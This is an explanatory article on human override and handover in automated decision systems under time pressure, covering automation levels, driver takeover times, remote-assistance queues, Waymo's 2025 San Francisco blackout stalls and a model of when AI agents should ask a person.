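# Human override and handover in automated decision systems under time pressure

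## What overrides and handovers are, and who decides at each level of automation

Human override and handover are the two ways a person changes what an automated system does while it runs. A person overrides the system by stepping in unprompted. In a handover, the system passes a decision or control to the person, or the person passes it back. Both become difficult when the system acts within seconds or minutes, as a car on a motorway, an infusion pump or a share-trading program does. Research on dividing work between people and machines goes back to the early 1950s, and much of the vocabulary comes from work on undersea robots, aircraft and process plants.

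In an imaginary factory that fills glass jars, a belt carries one jar a second past a camera, and software sorts the pictures into sound and cracked. Twelve seconds after passing the camera, each jar reaches an arm that pushes the cracked ones into a bin. Most pictures are clear, but now and then one shows a faint line that might be a crack or a smear of water. A tone then sounds, and the picture appears on a screen beside the belt with two buttons, "keep" and "reject". The woman who runs the line is some way off, clearing a jam in the labelling machine. She frees her hands, walks over and looks at the picture while the belt keeps moving.

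She is the *operator*, the person responsible for an automated system while it runs. In other settings the operator is a driver, a pilot, a clinician, a trader, a remote assistant for driverless cars, or the user of an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer). The *deadline* is the last moment when someone can still carry out the decision. The *time budget* is the time between the request to a person and the moment when their action can no longer help. If the jar takes twelve seconds to travel from the camera to the arm, the software takes one second to analyse a picture, and the arm must receive its signal half a second before it swings, then the deadline falls 11.5 seconds after the jar passes the camera and the operator's time budget is 10.5 seconds.

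The *default action* is what happens to the jar if neither the software nor the operator has decided by the deadline. Doing nothing counts as a default action, since the jar goes to packing if the arm stays still and to the bin if it swings. A default action is *silent* when the system takes it without telling the operator that it did so or why.

The picture on the screen is a *handover*, the passing of a decision or of control from the system to a person, or back. Here it covers one decision about one jar, while in a car it usually covers the steering and the pedals. An *override* is an action by the operator that stops, blocks or replaces what the system is doing or about to do, without a request from the system. If she notices broken glass on the belt and hits the stop button while the screen is blank, she has overridden the line. Because a handover depends on the system detecting that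 it needs help and an override depends on the person detecting it, a factory can easily build one and forget the other. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, similarly puts the allocation of authority during operation in one category and the built-in power to override in another.

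*Consent* and *veto* differ in what happens when the person doesn't answer. Under consent the system acts only if the person agrees, while under veto it acts unless the person objects in time. The jar line could show "Reject this jar?" and keep the arm still until she presses a button, or it could show "Rejecting in 10 seconds" with a button to cancel. If she can't get away from the labelling machine to answer, the first version lets a possibly cracked jar through and the second throws away a possibly sound one.

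### The ten levels

Consent and veto are adjacent levels on the best-known scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually condense it. The last column of the table below applies the condensed scale to a doubtful jar, assuming the software favours rejecting it.

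| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The jar goes to packing |
| 2 | Lists the possible actions | The jar goes to packing |
| 3 | Narrows or ranks the list | The jar goes to packing |
| 4 | Recommends one action | The jar goes to packing |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves | The jar goes to packing |
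| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The jar goes into the bin |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The jar goes into the bin and a message reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if she asks | The jar goes into the bin; she can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if the program selects the event for reporting | The jar goes into the bin, perhaps with a message |
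| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator | The jar goes into the bin |

Up to level 4, the computer does more of the analysis at each level, but the person still carries out the action. From level 5 up, the levels can all use the same camera, software and arm, and differ only in their timing and messages.

The step from 5 to 6 looks small. For an operator who is late it reverses the outcome, because at level 5 her absence works as a refusal and at level 6 it works as approval. The condensed wording that SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, prints for level 6 is "a restricted time for human veto", which leaves the length of that time open. So a line with a 10.5-second veto counts as level 6 whether the operator stands at the screen or needs fifteen seconds to reach it. In the second case she has no veto at all, and the line in practice runs at level 7, whatever its specification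 says. (Whether people use a veto that they do have time for is a separate question, and one for experiments.)

At level 7 she cannot save the jar, but she can see that thirty of the last hundred jars went into the bin, suspect a wet lens and stop the belt. A message after the fact therefore has some value where decisions repeat and each one does little harm, and very little where a single action does all the harm. Level 8 keeps the same record, but she has to open it to see it, and she has no reason to if the system is discarding good jars without her noticing. At level 9 the program decides what to tell her, following rules that someone wrote in advance.

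Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing all these levels on a single scale, because that implies more automation always means less human control. He proposes separate scales for automation and human control, and wants designers to aim high on both. The jar line partly supports his view. An operator at level 7 who can stop the belt and adjust the software's sensitivity arguably has more control than one at level 5 who approves jars one by one, with ten seconds for each.

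### Four functions instead of one scale

The scale can also be made more flexible by setting a separate level for each part of the job. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. On the jar line, the camera acquires the information, the software analyses it, a person or a machine selects "keep" or "reject", and the arm carries out the decision.

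Here are two ways to fill in the four. In the first, the machine does everything, but the operator can veto its selection. The screen shows the picture, the verdict "crack" and a countdown. In the second, the camera and the arm stay automatic, but the software only enlarges the picture and marks the suspicious line, without giving a verdict. The arm swings only when the operator presses "reject".

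Suppose a wet batch produces four doubtful jars, one second apart, each with a time budget of 10.5 seconds. The operator is already at the screen and needs four seconds for each picture. She answers the first request 4 seconds after it appears, the second after 7 seconds and the third after 10. When she turns to the fourth, 1.5 seconds of its budget remain, and she misses it. That jar goes into the bin under the first allocation and to packing under the second. She misses it because the requests arrive faster than she can answer them, not because she is slow.

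The first allocation, in which the software does the analysis, saves her time if she accepts the verdict. If she wants to check it, she has to work back from the conclusion to the evidence. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that this backward reasoning can bias people and turn a decision-maker into a passive supervisor. One remedy they discuss is to make the person commit to a judgement before the verdict appears. That takes extra seconds, which may not be available on the jar line, and they accept that high automation with little human involvement may suit time-critical work. Their 2025 workshop paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own, so it explains why the first allocation might go wrong but not how often it does.

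### What automation leaves to the person

The operator in both allocations sees only the jars that the software could not sort. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, based her argument in *Ironies of Automation* on such leftover tasks, mainly in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever he can specify and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody has designed that collection of tasks as a job.

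Automation makes the problem worse by eroding the manual skill and knowledge the person needs for those tasks. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Someone who has spent years watching the automation has become inexperienced again, yet is called on when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, since people readily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a worry that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

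An operator taking over also needs time to understand the current state of the process. Manual operators, she reported, would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. In that time they built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions rather than a list of readings. An operator who must take over quickly has none of this and acts on a minimum of information. The quarter to half an hour was a habit in the plants of that period, not a measured minimum for every system. Measured response times exist for some tasks, and they vary a great deal. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale on the jar line, where an operator who sees four pictures an hour doesn't know that today's glass is streaky, as a person who inspected every jar would.

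Keeping the person on watch does not solve this. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Making operators write a log does little to help, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer decides faster, and on more variables, than a person can follow, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. They can only judge whether a result seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the computer was supposed to improve on. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct and the person has to take over.

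Her advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. If a process can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, manual shutdown is usable. For somewhat faster failures, responses practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator may give operators more time. For failures within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She also suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift. The systems that need human help least often may therefore need the most investment in training.

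Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is only a few pages long and relies largely on other people's studies and on observation of plants, but the National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems* describes the job similarly. Its operators have very high responsibility and very little to do, and they matter at rare and unpredictable moments. Such work produces a condition usually called *out of the loop*, in which the operator has stopped following the situation because the system was handling it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley use the phrase more broadly, for the tasks themselves, including deciding whether to intervene and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions. By that definition, answering a request under consent or veto is out-of-the-loop work even when the operator is alert.

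### Whether the level predicts how people perform

If full automation puts people out of the loop, an obvious remedy is to automate only partly. For this reason, Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation in a dynamic control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. This remedy assumes that knowing the level of automation helps a designer predict how the operator will perform.

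The lumberjack effect is named after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall." The claim is that more automation improves the joint performance of operator and system while the automation works, but worsens it when the automation fails, because the operator has lost track of events. Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in 2014 when they pooled 18 studies.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at who took part in those studies. Only four of the 18 had any participants who were not students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of a consistent effect across the four. They also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scope simulator, and found no relation between the degree of automation and routine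 performance or workload. The operators' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on, rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls.

Practitioners have also complained about levels of automation. Several airlines wrote the levels into their policies as a simple ranking but later dropped it, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in ways that have no single order. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings on the concept asked whether anyone in the room found it useful, and nobody did.

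Defenders of the model proposed changes to it and disputed the evidence against it. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simpler and more elaborate versions could address some of the doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported a full-scope simulator test with expert operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had too little statistical power. They also questioned its measures and thought it played down what the experts said about their own experience. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

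The point about statistical power is fair, because a study too small to detect an effect is weak evidence that the effect is absent. But evidence that the effect holds for trained people in real control rooms is still missing, and a small sample is a less likely explanation for the rise in situation awareness. None of this affects the scale's use as a description. "Level 6" in a specification still defines what happens to the jar when nobody presses the button. But it is a poor basis for predicting whether a trained operator will press it, and a designer needs trials with people who do the job to find that out.

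## Working out whether a person can answer in time

When a decision has a deadline, a trial has to measure the time from the request to when the person's action takes effect. The person needs time to become free, notice the request, understand the situation, decide, and act. The designer adds up these five times and compares the total with the time budget.

Suppose the jar-line operator is clearing the jam in the labelling machine. The tone takes one second to catch her attention. She needs three seconds to free her hands and seven to walk over, then two and a half to make out the picture, one to decide and half a second to press the button. That comes to 15 seconds, but her time budget is 10.5.

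The parts matter more to the designer than the total because they show which repairs are worth paying for. A sharper picture might save one second, which isn't enough. A second screen on the labelling machine would remove the seven-second walk and cut her answer time to 8 seconds. The designer could also lengthen the belt between the camera and the arm. Adding five seconds would give her 15.5 seconds to answer, which leaves half a second to spare on an ordinary day.

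Half a second is very little, because a sum of typical times describes only a typical response. Adding up the slowest time for each part gives too long a total, because one person is unlikely to be that slow at all five. The parts also overlap, since she can start thinking about wet glass while she walks. The sum is therefore useful for finding the slow part, but the time to compare with the budget should come from timing the whole response, many times and with many people. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for drivers.

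### How long drivers take

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself in the conditions it can handle, and the driver may read or watch a film. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it sends a *takeover request*, which signals that the driver must take control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on what happens after the request. They define *takeover time* as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the driver turns the steering wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

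Some studies stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. The time to reach that point hardly changes from one traffic situation to another, perhaps because reaching for the wheel is largely a reflex. Timing only to that point leaves out most of the process of understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

The review takes its main figures from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. These are study means, so some individual drivers fell outside that range. Three of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, Körber et al. (2016), Li et al. (2018) and Yoon et al. (2019), give an idea of what affects takeover time.

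| Experiment | Situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Körber | Young drivers, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Körber | Young drivers, no other task, heavy traffic | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Körber | Young drivers, phone conversation, light traffic | 2.76 s | 0.88 s |
| Körber | Young drivers, phone conversation, heavy traffic | 3.66 s | 1.24 s |
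| Li | Young drivers, reading, no immediate danger | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Li | Older drivers, reading, no immediate danger | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |
| Yoon | Watching a video, visual signal only | 2.42 s | 1.09 s |
| Yoon | Watching a video, visual signal and sound | 1.97 s | 0.95 s |

Heavy traffic added almost a second in Körber's experiment, while the phone conversation added less than a fifth of a second. Other studies in the review found larger delays from tasks that demand more thought. Drivers also respond faster when a collision is close. The drivers in Li's experiment were reading and had no reason to hurry, so their slow times are hard to interpret. Age had an effect in Li's experiment but no significant effect in Körber's. The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time and warns that experimenters can rarely separate them, so a designer can't look up the right number for a new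 car in a table like this one.

Most of these numbers come from driving simulators. Four manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, which the reviewers averaged to 1.14 seconds. These records are weak evidence that drivers are twice as fast in real cars, because the people in manufacturers' test cars are probably watching the road as part of their job, while customers who have been told they can watch a film won't be.

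Takeover time also depends on the budget itself. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024) that the review includes, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds, and 2.98 seconds when they had 7. People hurry when they must. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the warning came too late, and drivers under tight budgets tend to overreact once they have the wheel. (What their steering and braking look like after a takeover is a subject of its own.)

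### Why the mean misleads

A time budget of 7 seconds is common in this research. At 100 km/h a car covers 194 metres in that time, so its sensors have to recognise the problem from at least that far away. Seven seconds looks generous compared with a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

Takeover times, however, are skewed to the right: most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. Suppose the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has this shape, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The standard deviation is an assumption, but it lies within the range of 0.80 to 1.84 seconds in the experiments tabulated by the review. Half the drivers then act within 2.4 seconds, 95% within 5.6 seconds and 99% within 7.9 seconds. About 2% have not acted when the 7 seconds are up, which is roughly 180 drivers if a fleet sends 10,000 takeover requests.

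The share of drivers who miss the 7-second budget depends heavily on the assumed spread. For the same mean, about 3 drivers in 10,000 miss it with the smallest standard deviation in the range, and about 3 in 100 with the largest. A designer therefore can't tell from the mean alone whether the budget is safe. Measuring the share directly takes hundreds of takeovers, because an experiment with 50 people may include nobody from the slowest 1%.

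The calculation also favours the system because it counts a driver as having answered at the first turn of the wheel, when the car is still heading for the obstacle. A driver who acts after 5.6 seconds has 1.4 seconds left, or 39 metres at 100 km/h, to change lane or brake.

### Budgets that adapt to the driver

Liang and colleagues call the time that remains after the first input the *takeover buffer*, and they recommend setting the time budget to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets ran from 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds in the same studies.

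The reviewers describe an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the time budget grows past the takeover time, peaks, and then slowly declines. A driver who gets a request long before anything is visibly wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The rising side of the curve has good support, but the falling side is less secure because it rests largely on inefficiency and annoyance, and the reviewers themselves expect safety to stay high past the peak. They proposed the curve as a hypothesis for future experiments and did not fit it to data. One study they cite even found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

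Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) put 57 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology to find out how large the buffer should be (*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*). The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the participants did a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would have hit an obstacle, the simulator beeped three times and showed a message, and the participant had to take over and steer around it. Each person did this nine times, with three densities of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task.

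Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made every measure worse, including the hardest braking and the drivers' own sense of risk. Drivers who had 5 or 6 seconds left after their first input did best, and those who finished their evasive action in under a second tended to be rushed. Most participants said they would have liked more than 7 seconds. The researchers used these answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

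The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports those numbers. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so only those who reacted quickly had a long buffer. The good results with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds may therefore show that quick drivers drive well, and the effect of longer buffers is unknown because nobody had one. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Compared with a fixed 7 seconds, the rule's average error in matching the time participants said they wanted was 13% smaller, but they mostly wanted more than 7 seconds, and a fixed budget of 9 might have done as well. As the researchers point out, no participant drove with an adaptive budget.

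Speed and sensor range also limit how long a driver can be given to respond. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers on the road a fixed 10 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres. If the sensors recognise a stopped lorry at 200 metres, the car must slow down to give the driver 10 seconds, however the response time is calculated. Liang and colleagues therefore restrict their proposal to situations that aren't urgent. When another car suddenly cuts in, the system must act or warn at once.

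### Half an hour and five seconds

Nuclear engineers often avoid the calculation by not relying on operators early in an accident. Under a practice common in several countries, automatic safety systems must keep the plant safe for the first 30 minutes without operator action, though operators may act sooner. The half hour gives them time to work out which fault caused the alarms, which is the slowest part of responding when dozens sound together.

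When two aircraft are on a collision course, the collision-avoidance system instructs the pilot to climb or descend, and it is designed for the pilot to start within about five seconds. If the instruction later changes, the pilot has about half that time. Pilots can respond this quickly because the system has already analysed the situation and chosen the manoeuvre, so they only have to notice the instruction and carry out a response they have practised.

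Five seconds are therefore enough for a pilot who receives a ready-made instruction, but may be too few for a driver who looks up from a film and has to find out what is wrong. A designer can reduce the time a person needs by automating information analysis and decision selection, two of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, but the person then no longer checks either of them.

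### One person and many systems

In all these cases the person has one machine to look after. If one person looks after several machines, the first part of the response, waiting until that person is free, can take longer than any other part.

If ten assistants answer questions from a fleet of vehicles and each spends 30 seconds on a case, together they clear 20 requests a minute. If requests arrive at 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour it stands at 300, and the newest request will wait 15 minutes, even though the assistants are working as fast as before. If the rate then drops to 10 a minute, they still need another half hour to catch up.

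A system with a short time limit fails much sooner than that. If each request must be answered within a minute and the assistants take requests in order of arrival, the wait exceeds one minute after two minutes of overload. From then on every answer comes too late, even though the assistants are working at full capacity and could still have answered two thirds of the requests in time by dropping those that had expired.

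Requests can also have to wait when assistants are below full capacity, because requests arrive in clumps and some cases take longer than others. If arrivals are random and case lengths vary widely around an average of 30 seconds (an exponential distribution, in the standard queueing formula), the average wait for a single assistant who is busy 90% of the time is four and a half minutes. With ten equally busy assistants sharing one queue, it is about 20 seconds. Pooling helps because ten assistants are unlikely to all have long cases at once. However, it relies on requests being independent, and a common cause can trigger requests from the whole fleet at once.

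Robotaxi companies around the world use remote staff to varying degrees (Insurance Journal, 2025). Outsiders can't work out how close the queues of help requests are to their limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that the senator asked seven companies how often their vehicles need help, and all seven refused to say. No US federal standard covers these operations. Several companies did disclose average one-way network delays, which were between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Those delays are a poor guide to how long a vehicle waits for an answer, since they leave out the time a request spends in the queue and the time the person takes to answer it.

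Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its safety requirements assume an assistant may fail to reply for any reason. When no reply comes, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. If the trucks meet this requirement, a long queue would delay them but not make them less safe.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and the city's Department of Emergency Management advised people to stay at home. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its driverless taxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

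A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases it first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits where it is for the reply. During the first five hours of a power outage, this caused no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 p.m. the confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and the replies slowed down. Some cars waiting at dark junctions added to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

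The filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the Commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo objects that the total overstates the problem at dark signals because it includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. The company had at first withheld the number. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. The company released the figures voluntarily three weeks later.

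The city gave a more critical account at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the incident. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually. The same summary mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. The writer seems to have counted stops as cars.

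Emergency staff also had to wait to reach Waymo by phone. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and in at least one case staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The telephone override therefore failed at the same time as the handover, and SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for both.

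Waymo's first public explanation is the most useful for a designer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a concentrated spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages, but the company did not change it as the fleet grew.

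The published numbers don't quite explain the backlog, however. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request, all between noon and 5.55 p.m., there would have been about 20 requests a minute. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles, though this figure is from February and may have been different in December. Assuming a case takes 30 seconds, 70 people can clear 140 a minute. So either the requests came in a much sharper burst, or the cases took much longer, or only a few of the assistants were available and certified for this kind of request. Cars may also have sent requests about traffic jams that the waiting cars had helped to cause.

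Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated about something similar. He had seen companies with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and thought such a system could make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. The order of the answers mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others, and freeing one car could be useless until the car in front had moved. He objected mainly to the waiting itself. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has no safe fallback and arguably belongs with the vehicles that still depend on a person.

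Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In a post quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he also called the failure entirely foreseeable. That seems fair, because a power cut darkens many traffic lights at once, and a designer could have multiplied the number of cars by the number of junctions in advance.

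Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo also described a system for ranking urgent problems and more training for its hotline staff. It declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity for surges in requests.

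Marking the region is the strongest of these repairs because one person decides once for the whole area, which removes the requests instead of answering them faster. It also removes a check that the company once thought prudent at each junction. Whether that is a loss depends on how often an assistant answered "no". Senator Markey asked Waymo for the share of requests in which human input changes what the car does, but Waymo gave no number in its reply. It wrote that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers, though some evidently did not at the dark junctions.

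### When an AI agent should ask

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of several AI agents that work for one person. Each agent has its own task and lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for equipment it is buying. In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, or withdraw one that no longer needs an answer. The person is available in a given period with probability *a* and answers at most one question then. The goal is to minimize the total cost of delay, searching, interruptions and answers.

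After sending its question, an agent with no other work left should go on searching while the person is away, as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

Here q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, η is the cost of the person's time for an answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, and c is the cost of a search. The person takes 1/a periods on average to become available, so the expected cost of waiting is w/a. If w and η are 1, c is 0.1 and the person is available half the time, the agent searches when its chance of success is above about 3%. If the person is available only one period in ten, the threshold falls below 1%, so an agent should put more effort into finding the answer itself when the person is less often available.

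A good agent may still ask often. If it has other work to do, it may do better by asking at once, since the answer can arrive while it works. An agent with nothing else to do should first look for itself. In one of the examples, under the policy that minimizes total loss, adding a single unit of other work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Allowing agents to withdraw questions can also increase the number of answers while lowering the total loss, because asking early becomes less of a commitment.

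The best order for answering questions depends on all the waiting tasks, so taking the most urgent question first can be a mistake. Suppose task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, because the agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately always gives the right order. Their policy calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another and adds up these delays.

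On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost on average 0.07% more than the optimum. A rule of always asking, starting with the most important task, cost 6% more than the optimum when the person was always available and 60% more when the person was there a quarter of the time. The researchers also had language-model agents choose suppliers while a script played the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, their policy cost 11% less than one that ignored the competition for attention. The 11% is an average over only ten sets of tasks, and results varied widely between them, though it is close to the model's prediction of about 9%. When searches were expensive but the person always answered at once, the two policies cost the same.

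The model has an important gap for decisions under time pressure, because it assigns the same loss to every period of delay and has no deadline after which an answer is worthless. A person who is available one period in four takes four periods to appear on average, but has a 24% chance (0.75^5) of missing a five-period deadline. An agent that minimises average loss could accept this risk without any sign of trouble. The model also assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't account for people who have approved so many requests that they no longer read them.

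### Decider, veto or review

Whether a person can make the decision depends first on what happens while the system waits. If waiting does no harm, there is no real deadline, and the system can require consent however slow the person is. An agent with a routine email to send can wait until morning, and so can a truck once it has stopped on the hard shoulder.

If waiting does harm, the designer has to set the share of answers that must arrive in time, based on the damage a late answer would do. A factory may accept losing one doubtful jar in ten, but for a car at motorway speed, one late answer in a hundred may be far too many. The designer then measures how long that share of people take to complete their response when the queue is as long as it would get on the worst foreseeable day, and adds the time the action needs to take effect. If the total fits within the time budget, the person can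 make the decision.

Whether drivers have enough time can depend on what share of them must respond in time. Under the lognormal assumption, 95% of drivers act within 5.6 seconds. If they need at least one more second to avoid the obstacle, as the Delft experiment suggests, the total is 6.6 seconds, which fits into 7 seconds. For 99% of drivers, the total is 8.9 seconds, which fits into Mercedes' 10 seconds but not into 7. With the widest spread in the review's examples, it rises to 10.4 seconds and fits into neither. The car must then be able to act safely by itself when drivers don't respond.

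When a person's typical answers fit within the time budget but the slow ones don't, the person can hold a veto. The system's own action must then be acceptable without review, because sometimes nobody will have had time to object. The veto can catch some mistakes, but the designer shouldn't count on it in the safety case, much as nuclear engineers don't count on the operators in the first half hour of an accident. A person's role can also change during a shift. Once the wait in the queue exceeds the time budget, the assistants can no longer veto an action in time, even if the button on their screen still works.

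If even a quick answer would usually come too late, the person can only review the decision afterwards. That suits the jar line, but not a system that can do serious harm with a single action. The person has to set limits on what such a system may do before it starts. If no limit makes the action acceptable, engineers should follow Bainbridge's advice and not build the system.

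## Letting operators set limits before the system runs

If the jar-line operator decides before her shift that every doubtful jar goes into the bin, the software can discard those jars without her input, even when four arrive in four seconds, too fast for her to judge each one. She has already worked out, without time pressure, what a faint line might mean and what to do about it.

She has also decided without seeing the jar, so if the washing machine leaves water on the glass, her rule will discard sound jars all morning. Setting limits in advance sacrifices some accuracy to avoid late decisions, and it works best for decisions that are frequent and similar. She can improve this trade-off by adding a condition that stops the line and alerts her if more than twenty doubtful jars go into the bin in an hour. With the belt stopped, she can take fifteen seconds to respond.

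### What an operator can fix in advance

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* takes its categories from the way people delegate to other people and applies them to uncrewed military vehicles. A supervisor can give a subordinate a goal, a plan, prohibitions, what Miller calls stipulations (things that must happen along the way), or a set of priorities. A machine given a goal, such as "keep the cold store below 5 °C", must reach it by any available means or report that it can't. A machine given a plan, such as "run the compressor for ten minutes every hour", must follow the steps whatever the outcome, even if the food spoils on a hot day. Because a goal alone permits any means of reaching it, operators usually add prohibitions.

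Many prohibitions are numerical limits, such as a top speed, a maximum dose or a spending cap. Others restrict where and when the system may act. A robot mower, for example, may be limited to the garden and to daytime. The operator can also specify when the system must ask for approval. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) compares an assistant who may commit $5,000 of a company's money without approval with one who needs approval for anything above $100. The threshold determines how many requests reach the supervisor, and therefore how long each one waits.

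Miller also assigns a level of authority to each delegated task, using a shorter version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The levels include consent, which he calls "approval", and something close to a veto, which he calls "override". They can differ within one job. For example, an aircraft sent to photograph a target might need approval to take off but have full authority over its route. Miller warns that a supervisor's intervention could come too late or destabilise the system, and his architecture does not solve that problem.

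### Calling a play

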